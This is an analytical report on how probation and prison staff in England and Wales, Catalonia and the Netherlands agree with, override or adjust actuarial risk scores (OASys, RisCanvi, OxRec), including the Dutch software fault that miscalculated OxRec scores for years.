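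None of these documents gives a national override rate. This could be measured as the share of RoSH ratings that differ from the score's band, or as the share of low-scoring cases that managers approve for the higher-risk team. HMPPS could calculate the first figure from the OASys database, which holds both scores and ratings. Moore used the database to compare how well the ratings and a violence score predicted grave offences, but did not report how often the two agreed.

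### Different ratings for similar people

Moore shows how far ratings varied between areas with similar cases. The researchers used age, gender and a checklist of ten facts from the assessment, such as a record of serious violence or the use of a weapon, to predict whether staff would rate a person high or very high. In 516,461 assessments from 2005 to 2008, staff gave a high or very high rating to 0.3 per cent of people with none of the ten items and to about 70 per cent of those with six or more. Although the rating is officially a matter of judgement, the model predicted it fairly well, with an AUC of 0.87 for the staff rating, not for reoffending.

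The predictions were much less successful for some areas than for others. The table shows five of the 42 areas for the second half of 2008.

| Area | Predicted share high or very high | Share staff rated high or very high |
|---|---|---|
| Lincolnshire | 9.8% | 5.4% |
| Sussex | 10.5% | 6.5% |
| West Midlands | 8.8% | 8.5% |
| London | 10.1% | 13.5% |
| Merseyside | 8.2% | 12.5% |

In the records, Lincolnshire's caseload looked slightly more dangerous than Merseyside's, but Merseyside's staff gave a high or very high rating more than twice as often. If Merseyside's staff had followed the national pattern, they would have given that rating to about 190 fewer of their 4,518 cases.

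Areas with many serious violent offenders and many people who used or carried weapons tended to exceed the prediction, even though the checklist already included both facts. The reverse might have been expected, since a serious offender stands out less where there are many others. Moore suggests that areas with a tough caseload are more inclined to classify people as higher risk. The checklist may also have missed dangers that were more common in big cities, such as local feuds, and the difference between areas does not show which staff were right.

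The national share of high and very high ratings rose from 5.8 per cent in early 2005 to 9.9 per cent in late 2008, while the predicted share rose from 6.2 to 9.7 per cent. Most of the increase therefore came from changes in the people staff assessed, not from staff becoming stricter.

Studies of inter-rater reliability measure how far different assessors agree about the same case, so differences in caseload do not affect the comparison. Moore cites a 2009 study by Morton, with three case studies and a sample of 178. In two of the three cases, assessors agreed poorly both on whether a full RoSH analysis was necessary and on the highest level of risk.

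If two assessors give identical answers about a man, the computer gives him a single score, so if they then rate him differently, at least one of them must have departed from the score's band. Widespread disagreement between assessors therefore makes it unlikely that nearly all ratings match the scores, unless the assessors also answered the questions differently. Three case studies are too few to estimate how often staff depart from the score, and Morton's work predates HMPPS's current four-step guidance, which is meant to make ratings more consistent.

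### What assessors think of the scores

Sarah Pike and Wendy Smith-Yau surveyed assessors for a chapter of Moore's compendium. They drew a random sample from the 8,810 people who had completed an OASys assessment between April and June 2010, with extra prison staff so that there would be enough to analyse. In April 2011 they contacted 2,223 people, and 1,093 (49 per cent) replied. They weighted the answers to match the workforce and interviewed twelve managers and local OASys leads. People with strong feelings about OASys may have been more likely to reply. Towards the end of the questionnaire, 15 to 20 per cent of answers were missing, and the researchers estimated these statistically.

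Ninety per cent of staff found their own RoSH ratings very or fairly useful for managing people's risks and needs, compared with 67 to 70 per cent for the three computer-generated reoffending scores then in use. Fewer probation officers found the scores useful than probation service officers, who handle more of the lower-risk cases. For the general reoffending score, it was 64 per cent of probation officers and 75 per cent of probation service officers.

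Experienced officers may have compared the scores with what happened to people they knew and judged them inaccurate. The interviews suggest that part of the gap also came from the scores' format and from not knowing how they worked. Some interviewees found words easier to use than percentages. A couple did not know that the scores also came as low, medium and high, or that they took account of circumstances that change. The interviewees were responsible for OASys locally, so the average assessor probably knew no more. Opinions may have shifted since 2011.

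Ninety-three per cent of respondents said they regularly used professional judgement to complete an assessment. The survey did not measure how often staff settled on a different level from the score, so this is not an override rate. Seventy-one per cent thought OASys called for about the right amount of judgement, while 24 per cent, and 32 per cent of probation officers, thought it called for too little. One interviewee said the "tick boxy bits" made it feel as though staff were not using their judgement when they were. Another thought assessors lacked the confidence to use their judgement, as well as the option.

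Many also lacked enough time or information, which makes careful disagreement with a score difficult. Fifty-six per cent said they did not usually have enough working hours to complete assessments, while 29 per cent said they did. Half of prison assessors and 29 per cent of probation assessors lacked sufficient information about the person. Some could not get earlier court reports, prosecution papers or records from the last prison. Assessors short of time might accept the score's band without much thought or repeat the rating a colleague gave last year, but the survey cannot distinguish between the two. The effect of missing papers is more straightforward, because an assessor who has never seen the prosecution file is less likely to notice that a score is wrong.

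### Answers that fit a conclusion

It is harder to find out whether staff shape their answers to suit a level they have already chosen. Moore cites a Canadian study by Kelly Hannah-Moffat and two colleagues, who interviewed 71 correctional workers. The workers used considerable judgement in selecting information, choosing which other people to consult, calculating the scores and deciding how far the result should determine their recommendations. This freedom makes it possible to adjust answers to reach a particular level, but it is not evidence that the workers did so. Staff in England and Wales may also behave differently.

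HMPPS is concerned that staff may also distort assessments unintentionally. Its advice on bias describes a worker who learns that a man misuses alcohol and concludes that drink explains all his offences. The worker still asks about other parts of his life, because the form requires it, but doesn't probe, and so may miss serious family problems. On an OASys form, this worker could record a severe drinking problem and mild problems elsewhere. The score would then reflect the worker's theory, even though every answer was honest. The worker isn't aiming for a particular risk level, as in input adjustment, but the effect on the record is the same, because the score appears to be independent support for a conclusion that helped produce it.

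Some evidence counts against wholesale manipulation. In another of Moore's chapters, Howard followed scores through successive probation assessments. Average scores fell during supervision, and they fell further for people who did not go on to reoffend. Current scores also predicted reoffending better than the first ones did. If staff mostly changed their answers to reach a convenient level, the updates should have added noise and made prediction worse. Howard's finding concerns averages, however, so a minority of assessors could still have chosen answers to produce the result they wanted.

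HMPPS could look for that minority in its own data. If assessors were adjusting answers to get people over a cut-off, unusually many scores should fall just above it, for instance between 3.0 and 3.2 per cent on the CSRP. The test would work best for people whose latest score crossed the cut-off because of one or two changed answers, with no new offence.

Prisoners also complain about the answers. Several Black and minority ethnic prisoners told Statewatch that assessors had labelled them as gang members without evidence. Others said their reports listed the wrong offences, or facts about a co-defendant instead of their own. One man said that after he challenged a rise in his score, staff accused him of "offence paralleling behaviour", meaning behaviour in prison that resembles the original offence. These are a few accounts collected by a campaigning organisation, and they do not establish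 whether an assessor made a mistake or wanted a higher score. But a prisoner may find a wrong answer harder to dispute than the written reasons for a RoSH rating, because the answer looks like a fact.

The people being assessed also have a motive to influence the answers. Sobanan Narenthiran, a former prisoner who now runs a social enterprise, told Statewatch that other prisoners had warned him not to speak too freely about the risk factors in his life. The Ministry of Justice refused to release the OASys manual on the grounds that people who knew the exact criteria might tailor their answers to get lower scores. Assessors have the manual, so by the same reasoning they could tailor answers to raise or lower scores.

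### The replacement for OASys

HMPPS is building a successor to OASys called Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths (ARNS). It began a pilot in December 2024 and planned a national launch in 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, a paper for HM Inspectorate of Probation, McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026) still expected ARNS to replace OASys during the year. The sentence-planning part of ARNS went live nationally in April 2026, according to *Prisons and probation*, a UK government page on its digital plans. The page's later progress reports, which run to September 2026, do not mention a launch of the risk-assessment part. HMPPS's March 2026 guidance still tells staff to record RoSH assessments in OASys.

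It is unclear whether ARNS will give staff more or less room for judgement. The Ministry of Justice promised to change how staff carry out assessments and plan sentences, but withheld the details because the policy was still under development. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues write that ARNS draws on actuarial data to produce risk assessments and plans, which OASys also does. They do not say whether staff will be able to override a score or whether the RoSH rating will remain a matter of judgement. HMPPS could keep the present rules whatever software it uses, because the four-step process is a set of instructions to staff.

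Statewatch describes OASys as an AI system, while McClory-Tiarks and colleagues say it does not use AI and contrast its statistical formulas with newer machine-learning tools. Whether OASys counts as AI makes little difference to an assessor who disagrees with a score.

Newer software may affect assessors' work sooner, by changing what they read before they answer the questions. Probation staff now have a search tool that finds related case notes even when the wording differs, and a transcription tool that summarised more than 800,000 meetings between October 2025 and June 2026. The transcription tool reportedly halves the time spent on notes. That could help the many assessors who say they are short of time, although McClory-Tiarks and colleagues caution that checking a tool's output can create extra work. A summary could also leave out a remark that would have changed the assessor's judgement.

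## Catalonia: near-total agreement with RisCanvi and what lies behind it

Catalan prison staff, unlike their English colleagues, can change the risk level that RisCanvi produces. The official in charge of rehabilitation says they hardly ever do, though interviews from 2022 suggest that they disagree with RisCanvi fairly often.

In *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias* (2023), Lorena Alemán Aróstegui, a legal researcher at the Public University of Navarre, reports on 20 interviews she carried out between June and October. Ten were with staff at two prisons, Mas d'Enric in Tarragona and Ponent in Lleida. At each prison she spoke to a lawyer, a psychologist, an educator, a social worker and a manager who validates assessments. She also interviewed three officials at headquarters, three judges, three defence lawyers and, in a joint interview, two prosecutors.

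She chose people for what they knew and did not aim for a representative sample. Two validators out of about 100 can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is. She is a critic of RisCanvi and concludes that the law should ban such tools from decisions about a prisoner's liberty, but officials at headquarters confirmed some of her least flattering findings.

### From evidence to a validated level

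The complete version of RisCanvi divides its 43 factors among four professions. The psychologist handles 14, the lawyer 13, and the educator and the social worker 8 each. For each factor, the person responsible briefly records the evidence. According to the official manual, they should record facts at this stage, not opinions. Under "conflicts with other inmates", for example, the educator might record two fights and their dates, without saying whether they amount to a risk factor.

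The team is then supposed to meet, compare its information and decide, under the validator's direction, which factors are present. The software turns these ratings into five risk levels, one for each outcome. By closing the assessment, the validator certifies that the team followed the procedure and had good enough information. The result is valid for six months.

The team can change a risk level it disagrees with. The manual doesn't explain what would justify a change, whether a change is ever compulsory or how to make one. Officials at the Rehabilitation Service, which oversees RisCanvi, told Alemán Aróstegui that clinical judgement always ranks above the tool. They want the team to agree on the change, give reasons for it, and change the level itself rather than the evidence or ratings behind it.

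Four specialists who know the prisoner are supposed to check one another's work. All but one of the team members said that the validator instead rates the factors alone, and most blamed a lack of time. One validator said "I do it alone" and described this as the way it should not be done. The exception was a lawyer whose team meets in a room with a projector, where each member reads out the evidence before they agree on the rating. The Rehabilitation Service knows that most teams do not work this way.

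The validators rarely have direct contact with the prisoners, so their picture of a man comes largely from the same 43 pieces of evidence that determine his score. A validator who agrees with the risk level has reached the same answer from largely the same information, which is weaker confirmation than agreement from someone who has worked with him for a year. One of the two validators said that not knowing the prisoners made it harder to spot inconsistencies. Both felt surer about factors from their own profession, and both had started validating before they were trained for it.

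### The official figures

Jordi Camps, the head of the Rehabilitation Service, told AlgorithmWatch that the algorithm's result matches the validators' decision "in 95% of cases, if not more". He told the newspaper El País that staff change the result in only 1 per cent of cases (Pascual 2021, *RisCanvi*). Neither article gives the count, period or definition behind its figure.

Both figures could be right. An assessment produces five levels, so if staff changed one of the five in 5 per cent of assessments, they would have changed 1 per cent of all levels. But Camps did not say whether he was counting assessments or levels.

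By a rough calculation, each validator would rarely see a changed result. The database that Dribia Data Research audited holds 174,874 screening and complete assessments from 2010 to 2021, or about 14,600 a year. With 100 validators, each would handle an average of about 146 a year. If staff changed the result in 1 per cent of assessments, the average validator would see one or two changes a year, or about seven if they changed 5 per cent.

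The two validators whom Alemán Aróstegui interviewed gave different accounts, and neither seems to match this average closely. One said that changes were routine and becoming more common because decision-makers pay increasing attention to the result. The other normally agreed with the level and had changed it very few times. A single figure for all of Catalonia may therefore hide large differences between prisons. Headquarters can see in the computer system whether a team has changed a level, so it could count the changes by prison, outcome and direction. An official at the Classification Service, which decides on short leave and prisoners' regimes, said teams make fewer changes than they should.

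Some percentages in the audit could be mistaken for an override rate. The auditors rebuilt the RisCanvi formulas, ran them on the stored answers and compared the results with the levels in the database. These differed in 0.3 to 8 per cent of assessments, depending on the outcome and version, with the largest gap for self-harm. Dribia Data Research treated the stored levels as the algorithm's output and suspected that the software or the data explained the differences. The audit does not mention changes by staff. The differences include overrides only if the database stores the final level rather than the computed one, and in that case they also include calculation errors.

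### Is the tool usually right?

As the first section described, RisCanvi failed to identify 84.3 per cent of the people who left Catalan prisons in 2019 and later returned. This makes it hard to accept the most favourable explanation for the agreement, which is that RisCanvi is usually right and staff can see that it is.

That figure depends on how a return and a miss are defined. Singh and Castillo count a person as having returned if, within five years of release, he committed a new offence that put him back in prison. They do not count going back to serve a sentence for an older crime or getting a community sentence. A miss is a person who returned although RisCanvi had not predicted it.

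The paper does not state whether a medium level counts as a prediction of return, but a comparison with the audit suggests that it does not. The table shows the audit's error rates for the complete version, first counting only "high" as a prediction of return, then counting both "medium" and "high".

| Outcome | AUC | Missed (high only) | Wrongly flagged (high only) | Missed (medium or high) | Wrongly flagged (medium or high) |
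|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reoffending | 0.65 | 81% | 6% | 63% | 17% |
| Violent reoffending | 0.68 | 72% | 10% | 45% | 31% |
| Self-harm | 0.80 | 51% | 12% | 16% | 40% |
| Violence inside prison | 0.75 | 44% | 21% | 18% | 46% |
| Breaking the terms of the sentence | 0.64 | 56% | 24% | 20% | 61% |

Singh and Castillo found that RisCanvi missed 84 per cent and wrongly flagged 5 per cent, which is close to the audit's figures for general reoffending when only "high" counts as a flag. The match is rough because the audit followed people released in 2015 and also counted new community sentences. But if Singh and Castillo also counted only "high", some of the people in the 84 per cent had a medium level on file, which staff could reasonably have treated as a warning.

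Older figures look better partly because they count medium ratings as predictions of reoffending. A 2014 official report gave RisCanvi a sensitivity of 77 per cent, which means that 77 per cent of the people who reoffended had been rated medium or high risk. According to a researcher whom AlgorithmWatch cites, more than four in five of the predictions of reoffending in the same data were wrong. AlgorithmWatch and Pascual both misreport the 77 per cent as the share of people rated medium or high risk who went on to reoffend, which makes the tool look much more accurate.

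The rates in Singh and Castillo imply that about 550 of the 1,881 people released in 2019 returned to prison. RisCanvi had rated about 85 of them high risk and missed about 465. It had also rated about 70 people high risk who did not return. Because it rated only about 8 per cent of those released high risk, agreeing with it nearly always means agreeing that somebody is not high risk. About 27 per cent of the people it did not rate high risk returned, only slightly below the 29 per cent for everyone released.

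RisCanvi's predictions were wrong for 28.5 per cent of the group. Even if staff had changed 5 per cent of all the predictions and every change had corrected an error, 23.5 per cent would still have been wrong. An agreement rate of 95 per cent must therefore include cases in which staff accepted wrong predictions.

However, a prediction that turns out wrong five years later may have been reasonable when staff made it. A man with a 27 per cent chance of returning will probably not return. The 84 per cent is evidence of automation bias only if staff had information that should have led them to choose a higher risk level.

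Singh and Castillo built new scoring formulas from RisCanvi's 43 factors, using outcomes from thousands of earlier releases. They then gave each person the lowest score that any of 78 similarly accurate formulas produced. This method missed 31 per cent of those who returned to prison, compared with RisCanvi's 84 per cent, but it wrongly flagged 28 per cent of the others, compared with 5 per cent. The share of correct predictions hardly changed, at about 71 per cent. The new method missed fewer people partly because RisCanvi rarely rates anyone high risk, and partly because the new formulas make better use of the answers on each factor. Validators could not have worked out the new formulas' weights by reading files, so most of RisCanvi's misses are poor evidence that staff were careless.

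A more modest version of this explanation is that people and the formula agree because they use the same facts. Carlos Castillo, one of the two authors, told Pascual that people who see the 43 answers predict about as well as RisCanvi, with an AUC of around 0.7. Two equally accurate predictors can still make different mistakes, but it would be surprising if they always disagreed.

The interviews contain a better example of a risk level that may have been wrong in a way staff could have noticed. A judge told Alemán Aróstegui about prisoners who have been out several times with the prison administration's permission and are still rated high risk for breaking the terms of their sentence. The judge cannot make sense of these levels and asks the teams to explain them. The teams know about the earlier outings, which should make them doubt the score.

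The judge has good reason to be suspicious, because this is RisCanvi's weakest scale. Its screening version, with an AUC of 0.57, flagged none of the people who went on to break the terms of their sentence. On the complete version, the audit's figures imply that at most about 1 in 100 people rated high broke those terms within six months. Dribia Data Research points out that few prisoners have the chance to break them, because they must first be allowed out. A prisoner who has been out repeatedly has had that chance, so his record is better evidence about him than the scale is.

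### Agreement under time pressure

All the team members complained that RisCanvi had added considerably to their workload and that they lacked the time to do the assessments properly. Some said that colleagues turn out assessments "like churros", and one said that people automate the work to survive.

The pressure comes partly from the rules. The treatment board, the prison committee that considers prisoners' first classification, changes of regime, leave and parole, cannot deal with these matters without a RisCanvi assessment. If the assessment is missing, the board may postpone the case to its next meeting. One assessment can serve several requests because it is valid for six months, but staff still have to keep all the levels up to date. Between 2010 and 2021, they completed 104,604 of the long assessments, which have 43 factors each, giving about 4.5 million answers in total.

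The interviewees described the shortcuts that result. Staff always interview a prisoner for his first assessment, but not always for later ones. They sometimes copy the old evidence without updating it. Some write a judgement where the form asks for a fact, for example by repeating the name of the factor. They may skip the question about sexual behaviour because it is awkward. Temporary staff have to complete assessments from their first day, and some leave before they get any training.

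If staff copy the evidence from a prisoner's previous assessment, the ratings and risk level will probably stay the same. The database will then record another agreement between staff and algorithm, even if nobody has thought about the prisoner since that assessment.

Accepting a level is also less work than changing it. A change requires written reasons and, if the team follows the official procedure, a discussion. One educator said she leaves levels alone because staff already have enough work and should not spend more time at the computer than in the prison yard.

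Staff also defer to RisCanvi for reasons largely unrelated to time. A psychologist said that staff do not know how the formula weights the factors, so they cannot explain or challenge a risk level. When they disagree with it, she said, they shrug and accept it because it is an algorithm. She described this as working half-blind. Several colleagues saw no reason to change the result if they had entered the evidence correctly and the validator had rated it properly.

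Meehl would have approved of that last attitude, and it is coherent. But it assumes that the formula is sound. Staff cannot check this, and it was doubtful for at least one scale, where the auditors found a cut-off that did not match the documentation. The attitude also conflicts with what headquarters says it wants. Training could correct this misunderstanding without giving anyone more time.

The interviews make it plausible that validators defer to RisCanvi because of their workload, but they do not show how much of the agreement this explains. Staff mostly blamed the lack of time for poor evidence and for validators working alone, not for the small number of overrides. Validators average 146 assessments a year each, or about three a week, which doesn't sound impossible, although many also manage teams. Comparing busy and quiet prisons would be more informative. Workload would be a much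 stronger explanation if validators with more assessments changed fewer risk levels for similar prisoners.

### Evidence "touched up"

Two of the ten prison staff said people sometimes word the evidence to "touch up" or lower a later rating. One mentioned drug use and past misconduct in prison as examples of such evidence.

This would be easy to do because the validator usually works alone from the written evidence. Suppose a prisoner tested positive for cannabis in March and has passed every test since. A colleague could write "positive drug test in March" or "a single positive test, with no use since March". Both are true, but the validator is less likely to mark drug abuse as present after reading the second. If she leaves the factor out and the risk level comes down, she may approve the result without knowing that a colleague was aiming for it. The record then shows full agreement between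 the validator and the algorithm.

When one of the validators disagrees with a risk level, she first goes through the evidence and ratings to see whether changing them would alter it. She overrides the level only if that fails, which is the opposite of what the Rehabilitation Service recommends. Because she looks for mistakes only when she disagrees with the level, she will miss mistakes that produce levels she agrees with. Her changes will therefore pull the levels towards her own opinion, even though looking for mistakes is good practice and some of the changes are surely corrections.

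Wrong answers can do harm even if the resulting risk level is reasonable. The factors marked as present guide each prisoner's treatment programme, so a man whose drug problem is no longer marked on the form may lose his place in drug treatment. Researchers also use the answers to build and test new formulas. If staff have been adjusting the answers for years, a new formula will partly reflect the staff's habits.

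Deliberate adjustment is difficult to distinguish from honest differences of interpretation. Almost all the staff whom Alemán Aróstegui interviewed found some factors ambiguous. When a prisoner moves to a new team, its members sometimes rewrite his evidence because they understand a factor differently, even though nothing about him has changed. The lawyer on the team must also decide which conviction is the "base offence". The rule is to choose the most serious, but one lawyer said that which one is most serious is sometimes a matter of opinion, and that the choice can completely change other answers.

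Evidence from two staff members and one validator is enough to show that input adjustment happens in Catalonia, but not how often. It would matter even if it were not very common, since adjustments in another 5 per cent of assessments would double the rate of disagreement implied by Camps's first figure. The audit's database covers 44,605 prisoners, so researchers could look there for scores bunched just below a cut-off, much as HMPPS could with OASys.

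### Disagreement that never reaches the level

Every team member said that RisCanvi's result sometimes differs from the team's view of a prisoner. Several said that when this happens, they leave the level as it is and argue for their own view in the written report. One lawyer's team, for example, explains in the report that a high level comes from static factors.

These staff leave the level unchanged because they don't think it binds them, rather than because they agree with it, defer to it or have adjusted the answers. Most said they can recommend leave for a high-risk prisoner if they have a plan for managing the risk, and officials at headquarters said the same. Alemán Aróstegui concludes that prison staff do not generally treat the level as decisive for leave, regime or parole, although it largely determines the treatment programme. The 95 per cent figure therefore measures how often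 the level on file stays the same, and staff follow that level in their decisions less often.

Their main complaint is that static factors keep the level high after a prisoner has changed. Singh and Castillo count 20 of the 43 factors as static, and progress in rehabilitation may not lower the score. That gives staff a reason to doubt some high levels, but their doubts may be wrong. A long criminal record may still predict reoffending in a man who is doing well on his programme, and staff who see his progress every week may give that progress too much weight.

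Even when staff openly override a level, they may have reasons other than disagreement about risk. The validator who regularly changes levels said that people convicted of sexual offences often get low levels, which staff raise so that they can prescribe intensive treatment. The Rehabilitation Service advises against intensive programmes when all of a prisoner's levels are low, so raising a level may be a way to get him onto a course. Anyone who later compares these levels with reoffending will be using high ratings that partly reflect a need for treatment.

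The other validator had only ever raised risk levels. When the self-harm scale comes out high and the team does not believe the risk is real, she leaves it high. If many validators do the same, the few overrides on record will mostly be increases, and levels that staff consider too high will be counted as agreement with RisCanvi.

Leaving a level unchanged causes few problems for the team inside the prison, where colleagues know how to read it, but it can have more serious consequences for the prisoner in court. Staff usually send the levels to the judge without explanation, and one lawyer said that they sometimes appear only as a string of initials for high, medium and low. Lowering a level may not protect the prisoner either, since Singh and Castillo mention reports of prosecutors citing high scores that teams had already reduced.

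Only one of the three judges interviewed knew that teams can change a risk level, and knowing this made him more suspicious of favourable reports. He told Alemán Aróstegui that when a team recommends leave but keeps the high level, he assumes the risk still matters, because the team could have lowered the level and chose not to. Yet several of the staff she interviewed leave levels unchanged because they attach little importance to them.

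## Whether staff notice a wrong score: the Dutch OxRec case

To find out whether staff notice wrong scores, a researcher needs scores that were definitely wrong when staff saw them. Dutch probation has many, because its software miscalculated OxRec scores from 2018 and nobody corrected the fault until government inspectors read the code in 2025. The Inspectorate of Justice and Security published its findings in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms") on 12 February 2026, and the probation services stopped using the OxRec the same day.

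### The questionnaire and the score

In the early 2000s the three Dutch probation organisations adopted the RISc, a 75-item questionnaire modelled on OASys. It produced a weighted total and a risk level of low, medium or high, and officers could put a different level in their report. *Validatiestudie risico- en beschermende factoren van de RISC* (van den Berg, Bruggeman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the questionnaire was slow to complete and that officers often filled in only part of it, but gives no figure for how often they departed from the RISc result.

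In May 2018 the RISC, a new instrument with almost the same name, replaced it. The officer answers 28 core questions about nine areas of life, such as criminal history, housing, drug use and attitude, and marks each area red, orange or green. No formula adds up the colours. The officer forms her own estimate of the risk, then compares it with the OxRec result, which the services call a "mirror" for her judgement.

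Officers filled in the OxRec last, and the software required them to enter their final judgement immediately after seeing the result. It also put the percentage and the risk level into the report automatically. The Inspectorate saw a danger of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Experiments have tested this tendency more directly. The arrangement also makes it hard to measure how much officers relied on the score, because one cannot tell from the final judgement what an officer thought before seeing it.

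### What was wrong with the calculation

The OxRec uses one formula to turn the weighted answers into a percentage for people who have been in detention and another for people who have not. The probation software swapped the formulas, so its estimates were too low for people who had been in detention and too high for everyone else.

The software also treated prisoners who had served less than six months as if they had never been detained. This alone would have given them the wrong formula, but because of the swap they got the right one.

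The third fault was a wrong weight in the formula for general reoffending. Drug problems should have had a weight of 0.571, but the software used 0.512. The formula is a Cox regression, in which a weight of w multiplies the rate of reoffending by e^w, so drug problems multiplied the rate by 1.67 instead of 1.77. A man with drug problems whose risk should have been 40 per cent would have been scored at about 38 per cent.

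Two further problems came from decisions about the model. The original Swedish version included questions on migration background and severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch services dropped the first question to avoid discrimination, and they had no data for the second. Nobody re-estimated the other weights without these questions. Instead, everyone received 30.75 per cent of the weight for a migration background, because that was the share of Swedish prisoners who had one. The software also scored everyone as having no severe mental illness, which made the score too low for anyone who had one.

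To estimate the combined effect, the Inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and scored each one with both the intended model and the Dutch version.

| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations where the estimate was too low | 75% | 58% |
| Average error where it was too low | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average error where it was too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |
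| Risk level too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Risk level too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Risk level unaffected | 78.8% | 94.2% |

The percentages for violence suffered less because the two swapped formulas are more alike for that outcome.

### Why the scores looked right

Suppose a 22-year-old who uses drugs and has several convictions is awaiting trial at home. The intended model puts his risk of general reoffending at 46 per cent, which is medium. The average overestimate would raise this to 52 per cent, just above the cut-off of 50 for high risk. An officer who knows his record would have no reason to find a high rating strange.

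The swap also preserved most of what an officer could check by common sense. Drug use still raised the score and a steady job still lowered it. Among people who had never been detained, riskier people still scored higher than less risky ones, because the software used the same wrong formula for all of them. The errors showed only when comparing prisoners with other people, and an officer writing about one suspect does not make that comparison. Officers could not trace the calculation either, because the software did not show the weights.

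The scores also never changed suddenly, because the fault had been there since the first day. Officers therefore formed their idea of a normal OxRec score from faulty ones.

Experience would not have helped officers much in noticing wrong scores. If the software gives a group of people a 40 per cent risk of reoffending and the true figure is 45, an observer needs to follow about 400 of them for two years to clearly distinguish the difference from chance. Officers also often never learn whether a person they advised on has reoffended.

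An officer's disagreement with the score was therefore almost her only sign that something was wrong. But some disagreement is normal even when the software works. An officer who thought "medium" and saw "high" could depart from the score and explain why, which might have corrected her report but would have left the fault in place for everyone else. The Inspectorate mentions no complaints from officers about odd scores, though it does not say whether it asked about them.

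The missing question about psychosis should have been easier to notice, because the officer may know a decisive fact that the formula lacks, much as in Meehl's broken-leg example. However, the Dutch form asks about psychiatric problems in general, and an officer could easily have assumed that this covered psychosis. The Inspectorate concluded that staff did not learn enough about the OxRec to recognise the people for whom it was less reliable.

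Managers had a much better chance of finding the faults. The formulas are public, so a programmer could have calculated a few test cases by hand and compared them with the software's results. An analyst could have compared predictions with actual reoffending, separately for prisoners and others. Officers' disagreements with the scores could also have helped. If their judgement was any good, they should have lowered scores more often for people who had not been detained and raised them more often for prisoners. One officer couldn't have seen this pattern, but it might have been visible in a year's records.

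No such check uncovered the problem. The Inspectorate found too few software tests, no regular validation and no single person or body responsible for the tool. Outsiders examined other aspects of it. Van den Berg and colleagues had 26,944 assessments from the first full year of use, all made with the faulty software, but did not examine whether the predictions came true. The public criticism in 2020 came from the law professor Gijs van Dijck, who argued that the tool's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The MP Van Nispen put that concern to the minister, Dekker (2020). The argument was about which questions the tool should include and gave nobody a reason to check the arithmetic.

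Based on the yearly totals, officers completed roughly 190,000 to 300,000 OxRec assessments before the services repaired the swap in autumn 2025. This is strong evidence that individual review does not work for finding software faults, but much weaker evidence that officers were careless, since most of them had little information that could have revealed the error.

### What officers heard about the score

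According to the training material, the OxRec only supplemented the officer's judgement, and staff could depart from the result if they gave reasons.

A training podcast from the probation academy, however, urged officers to use both the OxRec and their own judgement, but also told them that their judgement was as reliable as flipping a coin. That greatly overstates the research described earlier, in which formulas have a modest average advantage over people. The OxRec's own accuracy was not outstanding, with an AUC of 0.68 in the Dutch validation, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. The remark was also unhelpful in a way its makers could not have known, because it gave officers a reason to blame themselves for disagreeing with a faulty score, when such disagreement is useful information.

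In another passage, a speaker discusses what to do when the tool rates the risk as low and the officer thinks it is medium. The speaker suggests checking whether the percentage is only one or two points from the medium band, and adjusting the professional judgement accordingly. The Inspectorate reads this as encouragement to adopt the tool's result, but it could also mean that an officer may keep a rating of "medium" if the score is close to that band. On either reading, officers were supposed to attach meaning to a gap of one or two points when the average error for general reoffending was about five points.

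The Inspectorate also interviewed five officers. They said that the OxRec counted as much as their own estimate, that they had to think and justify less because of it, and that it could be decisive when they were in doubt. Some added that they still had to give full reasons for their estimate and could depart from the score. Five interviews cannot establish how common this was, so the Inspectorate warned only of a risk of automation bias.

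### How often officers departed from it

In 2023 and 2024 Dutch officers used the OxRec about 43,500 times a year. Their final judgement matched its result in 78 per cent of cases and differed in the rest, about 9,600 a year. In Catalonia, by the official account, staff change at most 5 per cent of results. Dutch officers did not treat the score as binding, but the Inspectorate does not report how often they judged the risk to be higher or lower than the score, or in what kinds of cases.

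The figures for sexual offending are a reason not to read too much into the 78 per cent agreement with the OxRec. For men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, officers use three other tools, the STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007. They get about six months of special training and can see how many points each answer adds. The Inspectorate found no errors in how the software scored these tools. The officers' final judgement matched the tools in 82.1 per cent of cases, slightly more often than with the OxRec. Knowing more about a tool evidently does not necessarily make staff depart from it more often.

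In a study funded by the probation organisations, Van den Berg and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each part of the assessment was related to the final judgement. For reoffending in general, the OxRec and the officer's rating of criminal history had the most influence, in about equal measure. Drug use, psychosocial functioning and attitude had less influence, and the person's social network made no significant difference. For the risk of injury, the OxRec's violence score had almost 4.5 times the influence of areas such as criminal history and attitude. For the risk that someone would evade his conditions, the officer's rating of his attitude mattered most.

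The researchers conclude that the OxRec supported officers' judgement without deciding it. The results are compatible with that, but the researchers' model doesn't isolate the score's influence. A man with three convictions for assault gets a higher OxRec score, and an officer who never looked at the score would probably rate him as more dangerous too. The model adjusts for her rating of his criminal history, but not for everything else that affects both her judgement and the score. Officers seem to have followed the score most closely on injury, which is somewhat reassuring because the fault affected the violence score least.

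The same study included an experiment in which 59 officers each assessed two fictitious cases. They mostly agreed well on the final judgements, even where they disagreed on individual questions. Such consistency is valuable, but it does not protect against a faulty formula, because two officers who enter the same answers get the same wrong percentage.

### How many recommendations were wrong

Nobody knows whether staff notice a wrong OxRec score. The Inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), states that the risk was misjudged in approximately a quarter of the recommendations. The full report does not support this, because its figure of 21 per cent for general reoffending refers to simulated combinations of answers, not to recommendations or real people.

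The simulation counts every combination once, however rare it is in practice. Half of its imaginary people are women, and half have a severe mental illness. Three of the tool's four categories for time in detention are for six months or more, so three quarters of the combinations describe people who have served at least that long. This is probably why the estimate was too low in 75 per cent of the combinations.

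In 2018–19, 58 per cent of actual assessments were for a court hearing. Most of those people had presumably not spent six months in detention, so the swap made their scores too high. Overestimates may well have been more common than underestimates among suspects awaiting trial, although the fault mostly led to underestimates according to the press release.

The simulation counts a level as correct if the intended model would have given it, and that model includes migration background. Some of the 21 per cent therefore comes from omitting a question that the services had good legal reasons to omit. The intended model can also be wrong about what a person will do.

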